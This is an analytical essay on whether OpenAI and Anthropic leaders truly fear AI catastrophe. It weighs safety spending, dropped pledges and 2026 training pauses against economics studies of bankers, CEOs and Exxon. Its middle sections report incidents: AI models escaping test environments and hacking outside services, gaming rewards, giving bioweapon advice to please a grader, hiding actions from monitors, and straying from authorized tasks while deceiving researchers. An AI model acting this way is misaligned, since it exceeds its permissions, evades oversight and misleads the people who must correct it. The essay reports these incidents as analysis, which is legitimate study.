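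Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force the company to pay for expensive safeguards or to pause. Dropping the pledge could make Anthropic more honest about danger, though admitting danger would also have fewer consequences for the company.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, TheZvi says Anthropic is giving up on hard commitments and will release models whenever it finds its own arguments reasonable. He adds that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Khlaaf thought the abandoned commitment had been marketing.

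Williams and Freund are fairly sympathetic to Anthropic. They already doubted that it would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they understand why some people have lost trust in Anthropic, which let the public think the promise was binding even though the policy contained an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version covered any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which could easily happen in a close race.

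The explanations for OpenAI's unmet pledge are almost as hard to tell apart in Anthropic's case. Anthropic had left its later safeguards largely undefined, so nobody could calculate what keeping the promise would require. That looks like mismanagement, similar to OpenAI's failure to define its 20%. The escape clause makes the promise look less sincere. Kaplan's argument fits a changed view of method, because someone can fear AI and still think that a lone pause won't help. There is also evidence for changed priorities. A week before the announcement, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported Amodei's admission that the company struggled to balance safety with profits.

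A changed belief is the least plausible explanation. If Anthropic had decided that the danger was shrinking, it would hardly have written that it could no longer show that its models' biological risk was low. About six months later, Marks said that the company's most senior people were the most worried. If he is right, leaders who feared AI dropped a major safety promise, and an observer who judged them by that alone would have misjudged their beliefs and could misjudge Altman's in the same way.

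A dropped promise is too weak as evidence to show that Amodei doesn't believe in the danger either. If he didn't, Marks, Hubinger and the departing employees would all have to be wrong or dishonest about people they worked with.

### What Anthropic spends on safety

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to TheZvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for the company's share sale. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, almost four times as much as a year earlier. The reported figures don't include how many employees work on safety or how much of the computing they use.

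Safety research would have cost about $1.8 billion in six months if it received 20% of that spending, or about $134 million if it received 1.5%, and Anthropic's published total would be the same either way. The total also appears to include the cost of running Claude for customers, so a comparison with OpenAI's pledge would require figures for both safety spending and research spending alone.

The most specific staffing figure is for a temporary move. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company transferred roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in early April. That is just under 3% of its September headcount. Some researchers also left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped building most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old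 work, and most had done so by early summer. The move was a sacrifice for a company with so many customers waiting, but its main purpose was to protect Anthropic's systems from intruders and keep its models from getting out. We can therefore infer little from it about how much the company spends on learning to control a superintelligence.

Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. They think such a promise would have required little from the company, and that outsiders could have held the company to it.

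No comparable figures appear to be public for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Eleven companies have followed Anthropic in adopting a safety framework, but these frameworks describe tests and safeguards and don't have to include a budget. Anyone who infers from safety spending that one company's leaders fear AI more than another's has no published numbers to rely on.

The prospectus is more informative about who is responsible. Under the arrangements in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake chooses most of the directors. Ordinary investors therefore can't outvote Amodei and his cofounders to make Anthropic move faster, but Amodei does need the investors' money. The Indian Express cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion in company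 agreements for computing power, chips and data centers.

One of those agreements is hard to reconcile with the argument that Anthropic races because it doesn't trust its rivals to be careful. Anthropic will pay up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, which develops the competing Grok models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Anthropic's leaders could reply that SpaceXAI can't train Grok on the chips Anthropic rents.

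### How a worried company was careless

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models were taking part in hacking tests run by an outside organization. The test environment was supposed to be sealed but was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic later admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the setup of the test environment. Its security campaign in the spring had overlooked such tests, and it had generally reviewed only a sample of the records after they were run.

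The company also had problems in training. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks in an artificial environment and gets a reward when it succeeds. If the environment is faulty, the model can earn the reward by cheating. By the spring, Anthropic was producing these environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings that turned out to be right.

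The company tested how much this matters by training a model on 80 faulty environments. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. To score well with the program grading it, the model was also willing to give advice on making biological weapons. Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same hacking simulations.

If OpenAI had published this account, critics would probably have cited it as evidence that Altman doesn't care about safety. There is better evidence that Anthropic's leaders are afraid of AI's risks, so haste and poor oversight are more natural explanations than indifference for what went wrong there. But they could equally explain what goes wrong at OpenAI.

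### What the companies stopped

OpenAI stopped more of its work than Anthropic did, and it had suffered the worse accident. In July its models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It first stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held its largest planned RL run for longer. Smaller training runs and tests continued.

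On 7 August OpenAI also said that Astra, a new model still in development, might be able to hack well-defended systems without human help. It delayed the release and voluntarily told the US government, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September the company was confident enough to announce that Astra would be available soon. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test in which the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI had restarted the large RL run on 28 August.

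Twenty-three days later, OpenAI had to stop again, pausing training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before restarting.

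Outside reviewers found other weaknesses. The AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research discovered a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its safeguards for released models, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

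Just before it resumed training, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to etnet's Chinese-language report *OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become worse in two respects: it didn't adequately stay within its authorized task or report its work to users. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, relays a harsher description from The Wall Street Journal, that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

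The table includes Anthropic's measures, mostly from its August post, and the delay Amodei announced on 30 November in training the company's next model.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long | Apparent trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Progress on its Mythos Preview model | Discarded three days of training | The model was gaming its rewards |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its RL environments | About a month | Faulty environments and messy code |
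| By 18 August | OpenAI | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Longer than two weeks | The same |
| August | Anthropic | Riskier RL environments and some hacking tests | Several weeks for most of the training | Unauthorized access by its models |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model reached the internet |
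| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | Poor results in safety tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Training of its next model | At least six weeks | Safety concerns |

Neither company has said how much these measures cost. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays", but it could presumably use some of the freed chips for other work. Cancelling the release hurt OpenAI less than the headlines suggested, because it launched an improved model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Customers who had expected an upgrade in October waited two and a half to seven weeks longer.

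OpenAI did publish a figure for one ongoing use of compute. It estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored. The percentage happens to match the 2023 pledge, but it applies to a much smaller amount of compute. For example, if the monitored activity used a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would use only another 2% of the total. OpenAI could still count this monitoring under Altman's later, broader version of the pledge.

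### Why they stopped

Fear of catastrophe is one possible reason for the pauses. OpenAI presents its August pause as proof that it keeps its commitment to slow or stop whenever continuing would be unacceptably dangerous, and says that it "put this commitment into action". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and has no obvious reason to flatter him, called the pause a positive sign.

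But most of the pauses followed a security breach, and a company can want to prevent another one without considering human extinction. Suppose a two-week pause costs $500 million and allows repairs that lower the chance of another breach by 20 percentage points. If another breach would cost $3 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, the pause prevents $600 million in expected losses, so even an executive who thinks catastrophe is impossible should order it.

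These numbers are invented, but they show what to look for. If the same company paused for ten weeks, at a cost of $2.5 billion, and got no further commercial benefit, its leaders would have to value something other than commercial benefit at $1.9 billion or more. A pause is better evidence of fear when it lasts longer than the repairs require, or when it starts before anything has publicly gone wrong.

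By that standard, OpenAI's decision to keep its largest run on hold after the two weeks ended is stronger evidence than the two-week pause itself. The company said it wanted better security and more evidence that its models were aligned. But it ended the hold on 28 August, and told reporters that it had begun training a model much more powerful than Astra on the same day, according to Nolan. A very frightened leader might have wanted more than a few weeks of evidence.

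Anthropic's measures in February and April are better evidence because they came before the July incidents, but they too have ordinary explanations. A model that cheats on its tasks is a bad product. Anthropic also said that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and any company would protect something so valuable from thieves. We know about most of these measures from a post that Anthropic published after its own models had embarrassed it, when it had good reason to mention earlier precautions.

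Avoiding legal trouble is also a plausible motive. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Australia's government complained that the company took almost three months to report that an agent had entered a government website on 18 June, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*. A company that knows its training can lead to break-ins and continues unchanged would struggle to defend itself in court, so its lawyers have a reason to recommend a pause even if its chief executive isn't worried.

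The companies' own staff were pressing them too. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for ways to slow the automation of AI development, and Anthropic says some of its senior leaders were among them. Besides Heidecke and Achiam, OpenAI had recently lost Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. One of its remaining safety employees wrote that the past few months had been "hell" and that he had missed his sister's wedding. Altman needs people like that employee, so Altman had a reason to slow down even if he did not share their fears. Leike thought the compute pledge had helped OpenAI keep such people in 2023, and a pause could do the same.

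### Did the share offerings encourage caution?

Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which could have made them more cautious or less. Another attack could frighten investors, so a pause might protect the share price. But investors also pay for growth, and a company that keeps stopping its training may look like a poor investment. A planned offering could explain a decision to pause or a decision to keep training, so it doesn't explain either very well.

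Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but the warning is part of more than 90 pages of risk factors that also cover copyright disputes and special taxes on AI. American companies list such risks partly so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned. TheZvi thinks the document plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, and notes that the company won't slow frontier AI development on its own. If he is right, Anthropic expected investors to dislike expensive caution, and its precautions look more sincere because it took them even though they could have hurt the share sale.

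The November delay is harder to interpret. At six weeks or more, it is longer than either of OpenAI's general pauses, and Amodei announced it 11 days after Anthropic listed its shares. It looks like a sacrifice because it could annoy his new public shareholders. But they had already paid for their shares by then. They also had some warning, since the prospectus had disclosed in October that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, though it is unclear whether that was the same delay.

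OpenAI, by contrast, has put off its listing until next year and is raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors have just seen it withhold a model, which may reassure or worry them, but so far they seem willing to invest at that valuation.

### Applying the same standard to both

If OpenAI's treatment of the superalignment team shows that Altman didn't fear catastrophe, his decision to stop training in 2026 needs explaining. He may have changed his mind again. An attack by OpenAI's own models should be more alarming to a leader who had come to think the danger was small than to one who merely cared more about revenue. The pauses might therefore seem to suggest that the earlier neglect came from a changed belief.

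The Hugging Face attack increased the apparent danger, and it also raised the commercial cost of another accident. An outsider who sees only that OpenAI became more careful can't tell which of the two Altman was responding to.

A rough calculation shows how little the pauses should change anyone's opinion. Suppose leaders who fear catastrophe have a 95% chance of pausing after their models hack another company, while leaders who don't have a 75% chance. An observer who was 50% confident that the leaders fear catastrophe should then become 56% confident. If the unmet compute pledge is about 1.3 times as likely under leaders who don't fear catastrophe, counting it too would bring the observer back to about 50%.

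Anthropic's dropped promise was also a poor guide to whether the company would stop for safety's sake. Within the same year, it went on to discard training, freeze its environments and delay a model. OpenAI paused more widely, though it had never made quite the same promise.

A simple explanation fits what the two companies did in 2026. They spent time and money on safety when an accident or a visible fault had made neglecting it bad for business. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so no accident has prompted research on controlling one, and OpenAI left that research short of chips. Leaders could behave this way whether they worry constantly about extinction or never think about it.

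## How have researchers separated belief from motive in other industries?

When the American housing market crashed in 2007, the public wanted to know whether Wall Street had expected it. Banks had bundled home loans, many of them bad, into securities and sold them to investors, which is called securitisation. The bankers may have known that prices would collapse and put their bonuses ahead of other people's savings, or they may have made a mistake, in which case changing how they were paid might not prevent another. Their actions at work fit both explanations, just as a small safety budget fits several explanations of what a chief executive believes.

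### Bankers who bought houses

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, looked at what bankers did with their own homes. Managers could profit at work from packaging mortgages while other people carried much of the risk, but they risked their own money when they bought a house. Those who expected a crash had good reason to sell, or at least to stop buying.

The three economists took names from the guest list of the securitisation industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006, until they had 400 people whose property records they could find. Most were vice presidents or managing directors. The economists preferred them to chief executives because people at this level priced the securities and worked closest to the housing market. For comparison, they chose 400 analysts who followed large companies other than housebuilders, and 400 lawyers who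 didn't practise real estate law. The analysts worked for similar firms, and their pay had also been rising.

The managers did none of the things that would suggest they saw the crash coming. They did not sell homes in 2004–2006, avoid second homes or more expensive ones, earn better returns on property than the other groups, or spend cautiously relative to their incomes.

| | Securitisation managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
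|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Second or more expensive homes bought in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Average price of a home bought in 2004–2006, as a multiple of income | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Gain or loss from trading homes in 2000–2010, compared with keeping the original ones | −3.8% | −2.0% | −2.0% |

After the economists adjusted for age and for already owning several homes, the managers made about seven more purchases per 100 people than the analysts in 2005, a difference too large to attribute to chance. They made about four more per 100 than the lawyers, which could have been chance. The gap between managers and analysts was widest in Southern California, where the bubble was much bigger than in New York. Managers who sold mortgage securities, whom critics most suspected of knowing better, did worse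 with their own homes than those who bought the securities.

The managers borrowed about the same share of the price as the analysts, and showed little preference for states where a lender can't pursue a defaulting owner's other assets. This makes it less likely that they foresaw the crash but bought houses anyway because they had bonuses to spend or could leave the losses to a lender. They did sell more homes in 2007 and 2008, but most of those sales came from people who had lost their jobs, so they seem to reflect distress more than foresight.

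Cheng and colleagues couldn't see the managers' other investments, so some may have bet against housing elsewhere, though such bets were difficult and expensive. A manager's choices about his own house also don't show what he thought of loans to much poorer borrowers. He may also have had no reasonable way to foresee the crash, though in an earlier draft by Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012), real estate lawyers did better with their homes than the securitisation managers did.

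The evidence suggests that bankers misjudged the housing market rather than knowingly sold bad investments, but their pay may still have contributed. The economists note that bad incentives can distort beliefs, so a manager paid to package mortgages may have talked himself into thinking that house prices would keep rising. His own home purchases can show that he believed this, but not why he did. An AI executive whose fortune depends on the next model could also come to believe sincerely that the model is safe.

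### Chief executives who kept their options

Most chief executives at large American companies receive stock options, which are rights to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. If the fixed price is $100 and the share trades at $167, using the option earns $67. Executives can't sell the options or bet against the shares, and their jobs, reputations and savings already depend on the company, so a cautious executive would use valuable options early and put the money elsewhere. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2004), Malmendier and Tate inferred that executives who habitually waited were too optimistic about what their companies would achieve under them.

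They studied 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994 and used three tests of whether a chief executive was optimistic. Chief executives met the first test if, at least twice, they used no part of an option in its fifth year even though the share price was at least 67% above the option's fixed price. Of the 113 who had enough such options to be tested, 58 met it. The second test was whether they kept an option into its last year, usually the tenth, and 85 of 661 did. The third was whether long-serving chief executives kept buying their company's shares, and 97 of 158 did.

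Malmendier and Tate then predicted that optimists would invest heavily when their companies had cash and hold back when they didn't. An optimist overrates his own projects but doesn't want to issue shares to fund them, because he thinks the market undervalues the shares. The data matched this prediction. In one version of the calculation, each extra dollar of cash flow raised investment by 23 cents more under the optimists than under the others. The effect was clearest at companies that depended most on issuing shares. Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, also found that the odds of buying another company were 65% higher for optimists.

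People keep options for other reasons, and the economists worked out what each would predict.

| Other reason to keep the options | What it predicts | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Inside information | They wait only when they have good news, and beat the market | The same people waited again and again, and beat the market 46% of the time |
| Reassuring investors | Investment depends less on the company's own cash | It depended more |
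| Liking risk | They borrow readily, so investment depends less on cash | It depended more |
| Delaying tax | No effect on the company's investment, and no reason to buy more shares | Investment was affected, and many bought more shares |
| Putting things off | Few other trades | More than 68% of those who kept an option into its last year had traded in the previous two years |

To further check whether inside information explained the result, Malmendier and Tate looked separately at the chief executives who lost money on at least one option by waiting. These executives can't all have been acting on good private news, yet their companies' investment depended on cash to almost exactly the same extent.

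The economists could separate the explanations because they observed many people choosing repeatedly and could compare two kinds of choice. Exercising one stock option late fits every explanation in the table, but a habit of doing so, together with a pattern of investment, fits optimism much better than it fits the others.

The measure is still rough. Malmendier and Tate (2015), in *Behavioral CEOs*, repeated the exercise with newer data and classed about 40% of chief executives as overconfident, twice the share in the earlier sample. Optimism may have spread, but companies had also begun granting far more options, so more executives could meet the test's criteria. Two databases that should have identified the same people agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.56. In the test's favor, *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* compares it with detailed personality assessments and finds that the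 executives it identifies have many traits of overconfident people, including lower general ability.

Other researchers have compared managers' profit forecasts with actual profits, or asked managers for forecasts directly. In surveys that Malmendier and Tate describe, finance chiefs gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return. The return fell within that range only 36% of the time. Even an AI leader who honestly reports a 10% chance of catastrophe may therefore misjudge his own uncertainty. Scoring AI leaders' public predictions about new models would reveal such errors, but not whether a leader was mistaken or had exaggerated on purpose.

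### What Exxon's scientists predicted

An oil company's executives might keep selling oil because they doubt that it warms the planet, or because they care more about profit. To find out what people at Exxon expected, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined the company's own records in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). The records contained global warming projections from 1977 to 2003, many of which Exxon's scientists had modelled themselves (Skeptical Science, *New paper*, 2023). One set, from 1982, was labelled "proprietary".

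The researchers compared the projections with the temperatures that followed. In a conference summary, Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes (2023) report that the projections were mostly accurate and at least as good as those of academic and government scientists. The company's scientists had also rightly dismissed the idea of a coming ice age, correctly predicted when human-caused warming would first be detectable, and made a reasonable estimate of how much carbon the world could emit and stay below 2°C of warming.

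In public, Exxon exaggerated the uncertainty, criticised climate models and feigned ignorance about when, or whether, warming would be measurable, according to Supran in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023). It also ran advertisements suggesting that scientists were divided. The University of Notre Dame's *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* carries what appears to be the company's defence, that its understanding "developed along with that of the broader scientific community". The comparison of projections supports that defence, because Exxon's scientists broadly agreed with outside experts, but it doesn't explain why the company's advertisements contradicted both groups.

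Supran and colleagues list the Rockefeller Family Fund and Harvard University as funders, but readers who distrust the funding can check the projections against the temperature record. A harder objection is that the projections were written by scientists, not by the executives who ran the company. To show that a particular executive disbelieved what he told the public, a researcher would also need evidence that he had seen the projections and accepted them.

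Even so, such documents are much better evidence of belief than spending is. A budget reflects a leader's estimate of the danger, but also how much he cares and what he thinks of the team, while a written forecast states only the estimate. People also have less reason to misrepresent their views in a memo to colleagues than in an advertisement, though employees who expect a lawsuit may write with a future judge in mind.

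Exxon described climate change in more alarming terms in private than in public. Coxon says AI executives do the same with AI risk, while Sacks suspects they are more alarming in public than in private. Researchers could test both claims by comparing internal forecasts from OpenAI or Anthropic with what their leaders were saying publicly at the time.

### Would a frightened leader sell his shares?

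AI leaders have large personal stakes in their companies, so researchers could study their share sales as Cheng and colleagues studied bankers' houses. Those sales would probably reveal little about whether the leaders fear extinction, because a banker who sold his house before the crash could spend the money afterwards, but an AI leader could not if AI killed everyone. Comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, TheZvi jokes that the AI might kill everyone, "but in that case the stock and the bond perform identically."

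The serious point behind the joke is that a leader's decision to keep his company's shares doesn't show how likely he thinks extinction is. Suppose he expects $100 of shares to become $200 in ten years if humanity survives, and $100 of bonds to become $150. If he thinks the chance of extinction is 10%, the shares are worth $180 to him on average and the bonds $135. If he thinks it is 50%, they are worth $100 and $75. The shares are worth a third more in both cases, so he has the same reason to keep them.

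That assumes extinction is equally likely whether the company thrives or fails, but the technology that makes an AI company rich could also kill everyone. In a simple example, two futures are equally likely. In one, AI becomes extremely powerful and the shares quadruple. In the other, progress stalls and the shares halve. Bonds grow by half in both, and only powerful AI can cause extinction. A leader who wants the highest average return, counting only futures in which people survive, should prefer bonds if he thinks powerful AI has more than a 60% chance of killing everyone, which means more than a 30% chance of extinction overall.

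On these invented figures, a leader who keeps his shares probably puts the risk below 30%. This would rule out extreme pessimism, but not Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% or complete indifference. A leader who sold might be terrified, or might just want to diversify, as most financial advisers would recommend.

How much a leader spends now is more informative in principle, because money saved for later is worthless if nobody survives. But a 10% risk over ten years is only about 1% a year, so it should affect his saving about as much as a one-point fall in interest rates. Nobody could detect that in the accounts of a billionaire who has more money than he can spend. House purchases wouldn't help much either, because a researcher who takes out a 30-year mortgage may expect to be alive in 30 years, or may expect a catastrophe before the later payments are due.

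Founders' share sales are better evidence of their beliefs about disasters that people would survive. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, Anthropic told investors that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure. A founder who expected such an incident soon would have a strong reason to sell first. But founders also sell to diversify, so we would have to compare his sales with those of founders at other newly listed companies.

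### What the stock market has made public

American law requires senior insiders at listed companies to report their trades on Form 4, one of the sources Malmendier and Tate used. Anthropic's insiders came under that rule when the company listed in November 2026. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which controls the developer of Grok, had listed on 12 June, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. OpenAI has put off its listing, so its leaders don't yet have to file Form 4 for trades in its shares. Alphabet and Meta have been listed for years, but their share prices depend so much on advertising that executives' trades reveal little about their views of AI.

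Anthropic's unusual share structure makes its founders' trades somewhat easier to interpret. Founders often hold on to shares to keep control of their company, but the seven cofounders' voting majority comes from a single special share, so Amodei could sell ordinary shares without giving up that control. The special share lapses only if fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days and another 450 days then pass.

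Someone who has promised his shares to charity isn't betting his own money in the way a homeowner is. A pledge may also be a way to gain influence over the company. TheZvi explains that Anthropic's employees get votes on certain matters almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to give away.

Malmendier and Tate's main test will take longer. Since 2006, listed companies have had to disclose each option their top executives hold and when it expires. But options typically last ten years, so an executive who received one in 2026 couldn't fail the test until about 2035. By then we may know whether the more frightening forecasts were right. There will also be only seven founders to study, far fewer than the 400 managers, so one founder's divorce could distort the result.

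The prospectus is a public statement that internal papers could one day confirm or contradict. In it, Anthropic warns that AI could grow beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control", according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The company also warns that if it uses its models to build their successors, flaws could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", and new models could arrive too quickly for it to test them properly, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. On TheZvi's reading, using AI to improve AI is also the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it.

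Anthropic's leaders may see the danger and have decided to go ahead, but companies also list risks to protect themselves from lawsuits. None of the passages that Mint and CBS News quote gives a probability of catastrophe, which an internal forecast might contain.

### Records that remain inside the companies

The table lists the records that would come closest to those in the three studies.

| Record | What it could show | Public by late 2026? |
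|---|---|---|
| Leaders' share trades | Fear of a disaster that shareholders would survive | Reporting now required at Anthropic and SpaceX, not yet for OpenAI's shares |
| Leaders' option holdings | Optimism about the company | Disclosure rules apply to listed companies; the main test takes about ten years |
| Internal risk forecasts | How likely staff or leaders thought a catastrophe was | No collection comparable to Exxon's |
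| Board papers | What directors and executives knew when they decided | A few OpenAI documents, through lawsuits |
| Compute ledgers | What safety teams asked for and received | Company totals, with no published share for safety |

Listed companies don't normally publish their board minutes, so Anthropic's may stay private even if the company goes public. Lawsuits can make such records public, as Musk's suit against OpenAI did, but lawyers ask for documents that help their case. The released documents may therefore contain little about extinction even if executives discussed it often.

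OpenAI almost certainly has compute ledgers, since it reviews its allocations every quarter. They would show what the superalignment team received and whether anyone ever budgeted the promised 20%. But even a complete ledger would be weaker evidence of belief than one private note to colleagues in which Altman or Murati had written how likely they thought a catastrophe was.
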